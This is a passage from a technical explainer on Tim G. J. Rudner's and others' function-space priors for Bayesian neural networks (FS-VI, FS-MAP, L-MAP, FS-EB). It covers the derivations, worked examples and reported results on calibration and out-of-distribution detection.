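# Tim G. J. Rudner on function-space priors and regularization for reliable neural networks

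## Priors over weights, priors over functions, and Rudner's first method

Tim G. J. Rudner is an assistant professor in the University of Toronto's statistics department, where he works on probabilistic machine learning, AI safety and AI governance. He earned his doctorate at Oxford and taught at New York University before moving to Toronto, according to his fellow profile at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Much of his technical work concerns how to give a neural network prior knowledge about the function it should compute, so that its confidence matches its accuracy and drops on inputs unlike its training data.

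Rudner gave a practical reason for wanting this in *Data-Driven Priors for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a talk from his time at New York University. He argued that models that work well in controlled conditions can fail catastrophically in unexpected ones, and that in fields such as healthcare these failures can do severe harm. To address this, he proposed a prior that draws on data and domain knowledge. The prior enters training as a penalty term, which he said is simple enough to replace commonly used penalties for networks of any size.

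### From weight decay to beliefs about functions

A neural network computes a function $f(x;\theta)$, where $x$ is the input and $\theta$ stands for the weights, often millions of numbers. Bayesian statistics treats those weights as uncertain. A prior $p(\theta)$ is a probability distribution stating, before anyone looks at the training data $D$, which weights are plausible. The likelihood $p(D\mid\theta)$ is the probability of the observed labels if the weights are $\theta$. Multiplying the two gives the posterior, the distribution over weights once the data are in:

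$$p(\theta\mid D)\;\propto\;p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta).$$

The posterior covers many networks at once. Networks that agree on the training data may disagree elsewhere, and their disagreement is a natural measure of uncertainty. Nobody can compute this distribution exactly for a network of realistic size, so practitioners approximate it or settle for one point. Maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation picks the single most probable $\theta$. Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the task becomes to minimize

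$$-\sum_i \log p(y_i\mid f(x_i;\theta))\;-\;\log p(\theta).$$

The sum is the ordinary training loss. If the prior is a Gaussian with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ for every weight, the remaining term equals $\lVert\theta\rVert^2/2\sigma^2$ plus a constant, which is the penalty on large weights known as weight decay. Anyone who trains with weight decay is therefore doing MAP estimation in parameter space (PS-MAP), usually without thinking of the penalty as a prior.

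It is hard to see what that belief implies for predictions. Suppose a hospital wants a classifier to be unsure about scans from an unfamiliar machine. To express this preference about the outputs $f(x)$ as a prior on weights, someone would have to know which combinations of millions of weights give near-even class probabilities for those scans, and the answer would change with the architecture. Many settings of the weights also give the same function, since permuting a network's neurons leaves its predictions identical, as Burt, Ober and colleagues (2020) note in *Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space*. Cinquin, Pförtner and colleagues (2024), in *FSP-Laplace*, call formulating a good prior on weights "virtually impossible". They add that the default Gaussian, which many people regard as uninformative, encodes incorrect beliefs, such as independence between weights.

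A function-space prior is a prior over the network's predictions instead of its weights. This makes it easy to specify that the network should be unsure at inputs far from the data, by spreading the prior widely over possible outputs there.

### How to tell whether confidence is worth anything

Calibration is agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. Suppose 100 predictions fall into two bins. The first has 60 predictions with an average confidence of 95%, and 51 of them (85%) are right, so the gap is 0.10. The second has 40 predictions with an average confidence of 60%, and 26 of them (65%) are right, so the gap is 0.05. The ECE is $0.6\times0.10+0.4\times0.05=0.08$.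 Lower is better, but a low ECE alone doesn't show that a model's confidence helps find its mistakes, because a model that gave every prediction the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy, would score zero.

Selective prediction tests that missing ability. The model refers its most uncertain cases to a human expert, and the evaluator scores it on the rest. If the uncertainty estimates are good, the score should rise as the model refers more cases.

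The standard measure of how well a model detects unfamiliar inputs is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the model assigns a higher uncertainty score to a randomly chosen unfamiliar input than to a randomly chosen familiar one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation.

Unfamiliar inputs are one case of distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data a model receives in use. Under covariate shift, the classes stay the same but the inputs look different, as with blurred photographs or images from a new scanner. Under semantic shift, some inputs belong to classes absent from the training data, such as handwritten digits given to a classifier of clothing. Under subpopulation shift, the same groups are present in different proportions, so a group that was rare in training may be common in use.

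### Function-space variational inference

Rudner's first general method for such priors is function-space variational inference (FS-VI), which he presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2022 with Zonghao Chen, Yee Whye Teh and Yarin Gal. The full account is Rudner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*. Variational inference replaces the intractable posterior with a simpler distribution $q$, here a Gaussian with its own mean and variance for each weight, and adjusts $q$ to fit the data while staying close to the prior. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over draws from $q$ of the logarithm of how much more probable each draw is under $q$ than under the prior. The usual form compares two distributions over weights. FS-VI compares two distributions over functions, and maximizes

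$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(y_D\mid f(X_D;\theta))\big]\;-\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_f\,\Vert\,p_f\big).$$

Distributions over the weights induce the distributions $q_f$ and $p_f$ over functions, because a network with randomly drawn weights is a random function. Since the network is nonlinear, its outputs follow no distribution with a known formula, even when the weights are Gaussian.

Rudner and colleagues deal with this by linearizing the network around the mean weights $m$:

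$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;m)+J(x;m)(\theta-m),$$

where $J$ holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. A linear function of Gaussian variables is Gaussian. At any finite set of inputs $X$ the outputs therefore have mean $f(X;m)$ and covariance $J S J^\top$, with $S$ the covariance of the weights, and the KL divergence between two Gaussians has an exact formula. To save computation, the experiments apply the covariance formula only to the last layer and use a single random draw for the layers beneath it. The approximation is most accurate when the variances are small, which sits awkwardly with a prior whose purpose is to be wide.

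The divergence between two distributions over functions is the largest divergence (strictly, the supremum) between the distributions of function values at any finite set of inputs. No one can search every such set, so at each training step FS-VI samples a few sets of context points, extra inputs at which it evaluates the network, and takes the largest divergence among them. Rudner and his coauthors call this estimator crude. In practice, it pushes the network towards the wide prior at the context points and, because networks are fairly smooth, at nearby inputs. After training, FS-VI predicts with the original network, without the linearization, and averages over several draws of the weights.

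In the main 2022 experiment, the team trained small convolutional networks on FashionMNIST, which contains greyscale pictures of clothing, using ten random seeds. They tested whether the uncertainty in the networks' predictions distinguished clothing from MNIST digits and NotMNIST letters. Context points came either from images of a single shade or from KMNIST, which contains handwritten Japanese characters. The comparison included PS-MAP and deep ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks.

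| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC, digits | AUROC, letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PS-MAP | 91.73% | 0.037 | 87.00% | 74.85% |
| Deep ensemble | 92.49% | 0.019 | 89.22% | 83.17% |
| FS-VI, uniform images | 93.13% | 0.012 | 96.23% | 95.02% |
| FS-VI, KMNIST | 93.48% | 0.010 | 99.80% | 97.26% |

These are large gains over ordinary training, and accuracy did not suffer. How much of the gain is due to the method depends on the context points. KMNIST contains neither digits nor Latin letters, but its handwritten characters look far more like them than like shoes, so choosing it amounted to a good guess about the unfamiliar images the network would be tested on. With uniform images as context points, which require no such guess, the best competing single-network methods came within one percentage point of FS-VI at detecting both digits and letters.

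FS-VI did less well on a medical test, diagnosing diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, after training on retina scans from the United States. On further American scans it reached a diagnostic AUROC of 88.5%, against 91.4% for Monte Carlo dropout, a method that takes little computation and averages predictions while randomly switching off parts of the network. On scans from India, taken with different equipment, both scored about 94%. Although FS-VI had been good at detecting digits among clothes, it did badly at selective prediction on the Indian scans. When each model referred the 70% of cases it was least sure of, FS-VI's AUROC on the remainder fell to 77.2%, compared with 93.0% for ordinary variational inference over weights. Referral also raised accuracy less for FS-VI, from 87.6% to 89.8%, than for the weight-space method, from 84.1% to 92.7%.

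Rudner, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2022) apply the same approach to continual learning, in which a network learns tasks one after another without forgetting the earlier ones. In *Continual Learning via Sequential Function-Space Variational Inference*, they use the distribution over functions learned on one task as the prior for the next.

### The infinite divergence

In 2019, before FS-VI, Shengyang Sun and co-authors used priors that were Gaussian processes, random functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A formula called the kernel sets the covariance between the values at any two inputs, and a modeller can choose it to favour functions that are smooth, say, or that repeat every twelve months. Weight priors cannot express this sort of knowledge. However, Burt and colleagues proved that the KL divergence between a neural network's distribution over functions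 and a non-degenerate Gaussian process (one that no finite set of basis functions can reproduce) is infinite.

A two-dimensional case shows why. Let the prior be a Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, and let $q$ be a Gaussian with the same mean but variance 1 horizontally and $\varepsilon$ vertically. The divergence from $q$ to the prior is $\tfrac12(\varepsilon-1-\log\varepsilon)$. This is about 1.8 when $\varepsilon$ is one hundredth and 6.4 when it is one millionth, and it grows without limit as $q$ flattens onto a line. Similarly, a network with finitely many weights can reach only a finite-dimensional subset of the infinite-dimensional space of functions, and the Gaussian process assigns that subset probability zero.

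An estimate of this divergence at a handful of context points can be finite even though the divergence itself is infinite. This helps explain how methods built on it could appear to work, but it does not make them sound. In regression problems with a known exact posterior, Burt and colleagues found that such estimates led to overfitting because they understate the penalty. They concluded only that this divergence is the wrong objective for getting networks to imitate Gaussian processes, not that networks are bad at imitating them.

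The same paper shows how to avoid an infinite divergence, and FS-VI uses this approach. If the prior and the approximation both arise from distributions over the weights of one architecture, the divergence between the distributions over functions can never exceed the divergence between the distributions over weights, which is finite for the Gaussians in question. This guarantee does not hold when the architectures differ. For networks with a single hidden layer and ReLU activation, a difference in width is enough to make the divergence infinite. Rudner and colleagues therefore put a Gaussian prior on the weights and use the prior over functions that it induces.

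FS-VI therefore has a well-defined objective in theory. In *Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks via Regularized KL-Divergence* (2024; UAI 2025), Cinquin and Bamler object that it achieves this by giving up the benefit function-space priors were supposed to provide. A modeller who must specify the prior through the weights again has to choose a weight prior, and it is still hard to know what that prior means. Cinquin and Bamler also report that rounding errors can make the two distributions fail to overlap in practice, so that training becomes unstable even where the theory gives a finite value.

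The first part of this seems right for structured knowledge, since no one knows how to choose a weight variance that encodes "repeats every twelve months". It is less convincing for the modest belief that FS-VI was built to express, because a large enough prior variance does produce wide predictions at the context points, and a validation set can help choose that variance.

Cinquin and Bamler keep the linearized network but regularize the divergence by adding a small constant $\gamma$ to the variance of both distributions in every direction. In the planar example, a $q$ lying exactly on the line would have a divergence of about 11 instead of infinity at $\gamma=10^{-10}$, the value they use. The regularized divergence is finite for any two Gaussian distributions over functions, and it approaches the ordinary divergence, where that exists, as $\gamma$ shrinks. Too large a $\gamma$ weakens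 the prior's influence. Across eleven regression datasets, their method had an average rank of 1.5 on predictive likelihood, against 2.7 for Rudner's. On FashionMNIST with KMNIST context points, it classified inputs as familiar or unfamiliar with 99.7% accuracy, against 77.9% for Rudner's, but its calibration was worse (an expected calibration error of 0.042 against 0.021).

That 77.9% is hard to reconcile with the 99.8% AUROC in the 2022 paper. The metrics differ, but probably not enough to explain the gap, and settings such as the prior variance may explain much of it. The performance of FS-VI seems to depend a lot on who sets it up.

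A Gaussian process prior helps most when it can encode knowledge about the problem. Cinquin and Bamler estimated currents in the Gulf of Mexico from 20 buoy measurements, using a kernel that encodes the physics of fluid motion. Their method's mean squared error was 0.021, against 0.034 for Rudner's. A Gaussian process with no neural network did better than both, at 0.013.

Cinquin and colleagues offer another way out, which is to drop the divergence altogether. Their method, FSP-Laplace, looks for the most probable function under a Gaussian process prior, which is generally a different target from the most probable weights. It adds to the training loss a penalty on the distance between the network $f$ and the prior's mean function $\mu$, estimated at context points $C$ as

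$$\tfrac12\,(f(C)-\mu(C))^\top\,\Sigma(C,C)^{-1}\,(f(C)-\mu(C)),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the prior's kernel. Deviations that the kernel treats as implausible, such as jagged ones under a smooth prior, cost more. After training, the method fits a Gaussian around the solution, using the curvature of the objective, to obtain uncertainty estimates; this step is the Laplace approximation of the name. Since the penalty concerns a single function and not a whole distribution, the mismatch that produced the infinity never arises.

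FSP-Laplace had a mean squared error of 8.9 on monthly carbon dioxide readings from the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, using a kernel known to suit them. The standard Laplace approximation had an error of 28.3 and a plain Gaussian process 35.7, although the Gaussian process gave better uncertainty estimates. On FashionMNIST images, FSP-Laplace distinguished familiar from unfamiliar inputs with 99.4% accuracy when it used KMNIST context points, but with only 79.7% accuracy when it used random ones, about the same as PS-MAP. Cinquin and colleagues concede that it is still unclear how to find good function-space priors for such high-dimensional data, for which nobody can write down a suitable kernel.

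## Most likely parameters and most likely functions

Suppose a model produces a single bump of height $h=\exp(\theta)$, and the prior on the weight $\theta$ is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.2. Under this prior, the most probable weight is 0, which gives a bump of height 1, but the most probable height is $\exp(-1.2^2)$, or about 0.24.

Both answers are correct, because a density measures probability per unit of a variable, and the exponential changes that variable from weight to height. Near $\theta=0$, a range of weights 0.1 wide gives heights from 1 to about 1.11. Near $\theta=-1.44$, a range of the same width gives heights from 0.24 to 0.26. The second range is about half as probable as the first, but its heights cover an interval less than a quarter as wide, so the density of heights there is about twice as great.

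*Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?*, which Shikai Qiu and Rudner wrote with Sanyam Kapoor and Andrew Gordon Wilson for NeurIPS 2023, opens with a version of this bump. Their model adds two bumps, and the data determine the height of only one of them well. PS-MAP and function-space MAP (FS-MAP), which looks for the most probable function, then learn visibly different curves from the same prior and data. Qiu and colleagues test the intuition that training should look for the most probable function, since people want a network's predictions rather than its weights, and find it only partly right.

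### How the choice of coordinates changes the answer

To re-parametrize a model is to describe the same functions with different numbers. If $\theta'=R(\theta)$ for some invertible $R$, the prior density in the new coordinates is

$$p'(\theta')=p(\theta)\,\Big|\det\frac{d\theta'}{d\theta}\Big|^{-1}.$$

PS-MAP in the new coordinates maximizes the likelihood times this density, so the extra factor can move the answer. Qiu and colleagues show that it can move the answer to any chosen weights $\theta_0$. They change coordinates to $\theta'=(\theta-\theta_0)^3$, applied to each weight separately, which leaves the probabilistic model unchanged. The derivative is zero at $\theta_0$, so the new density is infinite there, and PS-MAP returns $\theta_0$ regardless of the data.

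A milder example is $\theta'=1/\theta$. Written in terms of the original weight, a standard Gaussian prior then becomes proportional to $\theta^2\exp(-\theta^2/2)$. This is zero at $\theta=0$ and peaks at $\pm\sqrt2$, so PS-MAP no longer favors small weights. When Qiu and colleagues tried this reparameterization on a linear model built from smooth bumps, the PS-MAP solution used more of the bumps and gave a rougher curve.

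*The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) attributes this inconsistency to an unstated change of measure. A density is always relative to some measure of volume, and the usual formula implicitly changes that measure when the coordinates change. The paper proposes specifying a metric $G$, a rule for measuring distances between nearby settings of the weights, and dividing the density by $\sqrt{\det G}$. If $G$ changes along with the coordinates, the most probable point stays the same. In the cubic example, the infinite factor cancels.

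This makes MAP estimation consistent, but it still requires choosing $G$, which defines how we measure the distance between two networks. Using the ordinary distance between weights leads back to PS-MAP in the original coordinates, while using the distance between predictions leads to FS-MAP.

### The FS-MAP objective

For a network with $P$ weights, FS-MAP maximizes

$$\sum_i\log p(y_i\mid x_i,f_\theta)\;+\;\log p(\theta)\;-\;\tfrac12\log\det\mathcal{J}(\theta;p_X),$$

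$$\mathcal{J}(\theta;p_X)=\mathbb{E}_{X\sim p_X}\big[J_\theta(X)^\top J_\theta(X)\big].$$

PS-MAP maximizes the first two terms, the log-likelihood and the log prior. The third term converts a density over weights into a density over functions. The Jacobian $J_\theta(x)$ is the same matrix of derivatives that FS-VI uses to linearize the network. Multiplying it by its transpose and averaging over inputs drawn from $p_X$ gives the $P\times P$ matrix $\mathcal{J}$. The square root of the determinant of $\mathcal{J}$ is the factor by which the network scales a small volume of weights when mapping it to functions. Where that factor is small, many settings of the weights give nearly the same function, so the density over functions is high.

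For the single bump, $\mathcal{J}$ is proportional to $\exp(2\theta)$, so the third term is $-\theta$ plus a constant. Without data, FS-MAP maximizes $-\theta^2/2.88-\theta$, which gives $\theta=-1.44$, as before.

The correction term dates from 1993, when Wolpert derived it for a finite set of inputs in *Bayesian Backpropagation Over I-O Functions Rather Than Weights*. He treated a function as the list of its outputs at those inputs, with at least as many output values as the network has weights. He interpreted the term as favouring simple functions, because the density is high where large changes to the weights barely affect the function, and weights that can be imprecise take few bits to write down.

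Wolpert also addressed the natural objection that one could absorb the correction into the prior on the weights and train as usual. Doing so replaces the prior that expressed the modeller's original beliefs, and therefore changes the average prediction under the posterior. The correction alone does not change this average.

The finite version leaves open which inputs to use. Qiu and colleagues replace the list with the distribution $p_X$, which can cover infinitely many inputs, and recover Wolpert's objective when $p_X$ gives equal weight to a finite set. The distribution sets the geometry of function space, in which the squared distance between two nearby functions is the average squared difference between their outputs on inputs drawn from $p_X$. If only a classifier's behavior on natural photographs matters, $p_X$ needs to cover only those, and two classifiers that differ only on random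 static count as the same function. Qiu and colleagues call context points evaluation points. Unlike the context points in FS-VI, they have no preferred prediction and only determine which differences between functions matter.

Strictly speaking, a density over functions of infinitely many inputs does not exist. Qiu and colleagues avoid this problem by taking the limit of ever finer sets of points, as physicists do in lattice field theory, and they expect a more refined construction to agree with theirs. For FSP-Laplace, which has a Gaussian process prior, Cinquin and colleagues define the most probable function as a "weak mode". Roughly, a tiny ball around this function holds at least as much probability as a ball of the same size around any other function. They could only conjecture that their training target is a weak mode when they restrict the functions to those a network can represent.

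### A test with the right prior

To see what FS-MAP does under good conditions, Qiu and colleagues built a regression problem in which every assumption was true. The model is

$$f_\theta(x)=\sum_i\tanh(\theta_i)\,\varphi_i(x),\qquad x\in[-1,1],$$

where the $\varphi_i$ are sines and cosines at 100 frequencies. They drew the true weights from a Gaussian with standard deviation 10, added noise with standard deviation 0.1 to the observations, and gave both methods the correct prior and noise level. For $p_X$ they used the distribution of the test inputs.

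FS-MAP found functions with much higher posterior density than PS-MAP did, and it had lower test error across a wide range of sample sizes. With few samples, PS-MAP fitted the noise, and its training error fell almost to zero. FS-MAP's training error stayed around 0.1, the true noise level.

The correction seems to have helped so much because it accounts for what the prior implies about the coefficients. About 84% of weights drawn from this prior are larger than 2 in absolute value, and for those $\tanh(\theta_i)$ is within 0.04 of 1 or $-1$. The prior over functions therefore strongly and correctly favors coefficients near 1 or $-1$. A penalty on large weights does not capture this, but the correction does, because $\tanh$ flattens out at large weights. Wolpert had seen the same effect in a one-layer network with a $\tanh$ output, where his correction pushed the weights away from zero.

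The gains depended on the settings. With 400 training samples, the error fell as Qiu and colleagues added evaluation points, up to 200, the minimum needed to capture the highest frequency in the model. Concentrating $p_X$ on the narrow interval from $-0.1$ to $0.1$ made the result worse. When they assumed ten times the true noise, the correction outweighed the likelihood, and FS-MAP underfitted with a high test error, while PS-MAP changed relatively little. At a third of the true noise, the two methods had similar errors. This sensitivity matters in practice because the noise level in real data is usually unknown.

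FS-MAP also found flatter minima, where the training loss rises more slowly as the weights move. This follows from the objective, which penalizes $\log\det\mathcal{J}$. When a model fits well, the matrix of second derivatives of its squared error is approximately the average of $J_\theta^\top J_\theta$ over the training inputs. That average is $\mathcal{J}$ if $p_X$ is the training distribution, so the objective also penalizes curvature.

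Many studies have associated flat minima with good performance on new data, but the association is disputed. In 2017, Laurent Dinh and co-authors showed that the same function can have arbitrarily different flatness under different parametrizations, and *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) still counts this as a serious objection to using flatness as a predictor. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) cites much evidence for the association, but also reports synthetic tasks in which sharp and flat models both generalize perfectly. The flatness FS-MAP achieves is probably best seen as a by-product of its penalty, and its lower test error is better evidence that it learned good functions.

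### Identical hidden units

The Fourier model avoids a problem that affects almost every neural network. Consider one with a single input and two hidden units:

$$f(x)=v_1\,\sigma(u_1x)+v_2\,\sigma(u_2x).$$

Suppose the two units are identical, with $u_1=u_2=a$ and $v_1=v_2=b$. Raising $v_1$ slightly and lowering $v_2$ by the same amount doesn't change the output. Doing the same to $u_1$ and $u_2$ doesn't change it to first order. The derivatives in these directions are zero at every input, so $\det\mathcal{J}=0$ and $-\tfrac12\log\det\mathcal{J}$ is infinite. A network with duplicate units therefore gets the best possible FS-MAP score, whatever the data.

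Qiu and colleagues prove that, under mild continuity assumptions, $\mathcal{J}$ is non-singular if and only if the function's derivatives with respect to the weights are linearly independent over the inputs that $p_X$ covers. They also prove that if a linear transformation of the weights never changes the function, $\mathcal{J}$ is singular at any weights that the transformation leaves unchanged. Since hidden units in most architectures can be swapped without changing the function, nearly all architectures have these pathological optima.

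Some symmetries are harmless. In a ReLU network, doubling the weights going into a unit and halving those coming out leaves the function unchanged. This symmetry makes $\mathcal{J}$ singular everywhere, so the singularity does not favour any particular solution, and leaving the zero eigenvalues out of the determinant removes the problem.

Wolpert had already found infinite densities at networks with identical or disconnected hidden units, but he viewed them more favourably, as an argument for merging and pruning units. His argument requires the prior on the weights to fall to zero at such points, but slowly enough to leave some preference for networks nearby. The infinity itself is hard to accept as evidence for those networks, because a change of variables does not create probability. The region around a network with duplicate units has the same small probability whether we describe it by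 weights or by functions.

To make the infinite term finite, Qiu and colleagues propose replacing the single function with a narrow distribution around it and averaging over that distribution. In practice, they approximate this by adding a small constant $\epsilon$ to every eigenvalue, which changes the correction to $-\tfrac12\log\det(\mathcal{J}+\epsilon I)$.

This does not settle whether the most probable function predicts well. The usual Bayesian prediction is an average over the whole posterior, and it is the same whether computed over weights or over functions. With enough data, FS-MAP should come closer to this average than MAP estimation over weights does, because the posterior over functions becomes approximately Gaussian and its peak, which FS-MAP estimates, coincides with its mean, which is the Bayesian prediction.

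With less data it can be wrong, as the single bump shows. Before any data, the average height is $\exp(0.72)$, or about 2.05, because a few very tall bumps raise the mean. PS-MAP's height of 1 is closer to this average than FS-MAP's 0.24. When Qiu and colleagues widened the prior's standard deviation from 1.2 to 20 in the two-bump model, FS-MAP went from doing worse than PS-MAP to doing better. The wider prior gives more weight to heights near zero, while the data rule out very tall bumps, so the posterior over functions is concentrated around its peak.

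### L-MAP and its results

Computing the determinant takes far too long for a large network, because the time grows as $SKP^2$ for $S$ evaluation points, $K$ outputs and $P$ parameters, and $P$ is often in the millions. The same four researchers had published a tractable function-space method, function-space empirical Bayes (FS-EB), a few months earlier in *Function-Space Regularization in Neural Networks* (2023). For FS-MAP they derived a separate approximation, Laplacian-regularized MAP (L-MAP).

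The derivation takes $\epsilon$ to be much larger than the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $\mathcal{J}$. Then

$$\log\det(\mathcal{J}+\epsilon I)=P\log\epsilon+\sum_i\log\Big(1+\frac{\lambda_i}{\epsilon}\Big)\approx P\log\epsilon+\frac1\epsilon\operatorname{tr}\mathcal{J}.$$

The first part is constant, so only the trace, the sum of the eigenvalues, affects training. There is a cheap way to estimate it. Add a small random perturbation $\psi$ to the weights, drawn from a Gaussian with variance $\beta^2$, and measure how much the predictions change:

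$$\mathbb{E}_{\psi,X}\big[\lVert f_{\theta+\psi}(X)-f_\theta(X)\rVert^2\big]\approx\beta^2\operatorname{tr}\mathcal{J}.$$

L-MAP adds this quantity, multiplied by $1/(2\epsilon\beta^2)$, to the ordinary training loss with weight decay. It uses one random perturbation per training step, and the computation grows with $P$ instead of $P^2$.

The constant $\epsilon$ and the perturbation $\psi$ both treat every weight alike in the chosen coordinates, so the penalty changes if the coordinates do. L-MAP therefore loses the independence from parametrization that was a main attraction of FS-MAP, though it still favors functions that change little when the weights change.

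L-MAP had lower test error than PS-MAP on seven of eight small regression datasets from the standard UCI repository, and higher error on the eighth, Boston housing. Most of the differences were small compared with the variation across six trials. The clearest gain was on the Naval dataset, where normalized error fell from 0.032 to 0.018. On white wine quality, it fell from 0.758 to 0.714.

For images, Qiu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on FashionMNIST and on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes. They tried three kinds of evaluation points: random noise, the training images, and a related dataset. For FashionMNIST, the related dataset was KMNIST. For CIFAR-10, it was CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

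| Method and evaluation points | FashionMNIST accuracy | FashionMNIST ECE | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PS-MAP | 93.9% | 4.0% | 95.4% | 2.5% |
| L-MAP, random noise | 94.0% | 4.0% | 95.3% | 3.0% |
| L-MAP, training images | 93.8% | 4.3% | 95.6% | 2.6% |
| L-MAP, related dataset | 94.1% | 4.1% | 95.5% | 1.4% |

Accuracy hardly changed. Calibration on FashionMNIST did not improve with any choice of evaluation points. On CIFAR-10, it improved a lot when the points came from CIFAR-100, stayed about the same with the training images and got worse with random noise. Selective prediction on FashionMNIST improved with all three choices, from a score of 98.6% to 99.2%. As with FS-VI, much of the benefit on CIFAR-10 came from having suitable extra images. Raising the number of evaluation points per step from 8 to 256 lowered the ECE on CIFAR-10 from 2.2% to 1.2%, but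 made no consistent difference on FashionMNIST.

Two further tests on CIFAR-10 were more favourable to L-MAP. With ResNet-50, a larger network already trained on ImageNet photographs, L-MAP raised accuracy from 96.3% to 96.4%, which is within the error bars, and lowered the ECE from 2.6% to 2.1%. Qiu and colleagues also took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10.1, a set of similar photographs that other researchers collected later. Both methods were 89.2% accurate, but L-MAP had an ECE of 4.1%, compared with 6.2% for PS-MAP.

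Qiu and colleagues conclude that FS-MAP helps most when the prior is well motivated. In the Fourier problem, the prior described exactly how the data were generated. For photographs, they had only a sensible architecture and a mild preference for small weights, and they had expected little gain from translating such a vague belief precisely into function space.

They don't settle how much the dependence on parametrization matters in practice, but remark that "we are not reparametrizing our models on the fly". Researchers have also developed their architectures and training methods around the standard parametrizations, so these may suit PS-MAP fairly well. One reason for caution is an experiment in which Kristiadi and colleagues rewrote a trained network using weight normalization, a common technique that separates the length of a weight vector from its direction. They then naively recomputed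 the network's log marginal likelihood, a Bayesian score for comparing models. The score fell from $-212.7$ to $-227.1$, although the network fit the data exactly as well as before.

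## Function-space empirical Bayes: a training penalty on predictions

Function-space empirical Bayes (FS-EB) keeps ordinary MAP estimation but changes the prior. The new prior favors weights that are small and that keep the network's predictions at chosen context points close to undecided. In their conference slides for *Function-Space Regularization in Neural Networks*, Rudner, Kapoor, Qiu and Wilson note that leading Bayesian methods for neural networks did worse than ordinary training. They wanted to match the accuracy of ordinary training and improve on its uncertainty estimates.

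The four researchers cite Wolpert's correction term as motivation, but FS-EB still finds the peak of a density over weights rather than the most probable function, so its solution depends on the parametrization. FS-EB is more similar to the penalty in *A Neural Tangent Kernel Perspective on Function-Space Regularization in Neural Networks* (2022), by Chen, Shi and colleagues, including Rudner. That penalty measures the size of a network's function with the neural tangent kernel, which measures similarity between inputs using the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. FS-EB measures similarity with less computation, using features from a fixed network.

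### A prior from imagined observations

The derivation begins with $M$ context points $\hat x$ and a feature extractor $h$, which is a network with its final layer removed and its weights frozen. If no pretrained network is available, a randomly initialized one can be used, because even an untrained network produces more similar features for some inputs than for others.

From these features the team builds a simple random function for each class $k$:

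$$z_k(x)=h(x)\Psi_k+\varepsilon.$$

The coefficients $\Psi_k$ and the noise $\varepsilon$ are Gaussian with mean zero and variance $1/\tau_f$. The values of $z_k$ at the context points are therefore jointly Gaussian, with mean zero and covariance $K/\tau_f$, where

$$K=hh^\top+I$$

and $h$ now stands for the matrix with one row of features per context point. Two inputs with similar features have a large entry in $hh^\top$, so the random function tends to take similar values at both.

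The next step is to pretend that someone observed the network's outputs at the context points, with noise of covariance $K/\tau_f$, and that every observation came out as zero. The likelihood of these imaginary observations is

$$\hat p(\hat y=0\mid\hat x,\theta)=\prod_k\mathcal N\big(0;\,f_k,\,K/\tau_f\big),$$

where $f_k$ lists the network's outputs for class $k$ at the $M$ points. A Gaussian density depends only on the difference between the observation and the mean. This likelihood is therefore also the density of the network's outputs under the random function $z_k$, and pretending to observe zeros is a way of scoring how closely the network resembles that function.

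Multiplying the likelihood by an ordinary Gaussian prior on the weights gives a posterior, which becomes the prior for training on the real data. Empirical Bayes normally means estimating a prior from data, but here the data used for the prior are real inputs with invented outputs.

Taking the negative logarithm turns this prior into the training penalty

$$\frac{\tau_f}{2}\sum_k f_k^\top K^{-1}f_k+\frac{\tau_\theta}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

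The second term is weight decay, and $\tau_f$ sets the strength of the new term. The features are fixed, so the determinant of $K$ is constant and drops out. Hao and Kuruoglu (2026) point out in *Function-Space Empirical Bayes Regularisation with Student’s t Priors* that the method also avoids the linearization that FS-VI needs. It doesn't compare two distributions over functions either, so the infinite divergence doesn't arise.

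The first term has the same form as the penalty in FSP-Laplace with a prior mean of zero, but FS-EB takes its kernel from a network's features, so nobody has to specify one by hand.

In classification, outputs of zero mean maximal uncertainty. The outputs $f_k$ are logits, which the network exponentiates and rescales to get probabilities. With ten classes and all ten logits at zero, each class gets a probability of 10%. Raising one logit to 5 gives its class about 94%. Pulling the logits towards zero at a context point therefore pulls the prediction towards equal probabilities for all classes. In regression, the same penalty would instead pull the predicted value towards zero.

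### Why disagreement costs more

Take two context points whose single feature is 1, so that the feature extractor cannot tell them apart. Then

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad K^{-1}=\frac13\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

If the network's logits for some class are $(2,2)$, then $f^\top K^{-1}f=8/3$; if they are $(2,-2)$, it is 8. Both pairs are equally far from zero, but the penalty is three times as large when the network gives opposite answers to two similar inputs. If the inputs had unrelated features of the same length, $K$ would be twice the identity matrix and either pair would give 4. Similarity between inputs therefore lowers the penalty for agreement and raises it for disagreement.

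The penalty can also be written as a small regression problem:

$$f^\top K^{-1}f=\min_w\;\lVert f-hw\rVert^2+\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

The penalty measures how well a weighted sum of the fixed features can explain the network's outputs. It adds the size of the unexplained part to the size of the weights $w$, and takes the smallest total over all $w$. For $(2,2)$ the best $w$ is $4/3$, which explains most of the outputs. For $(2,-2)$ it is 0, because no multiple of a shared feature can produce opposite signs. Confident predictions at context points are therefore penalized less when they follow patterns that the features already contain, so the choice of feature extractor matters, and a good pretrained one should help.

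### One training step

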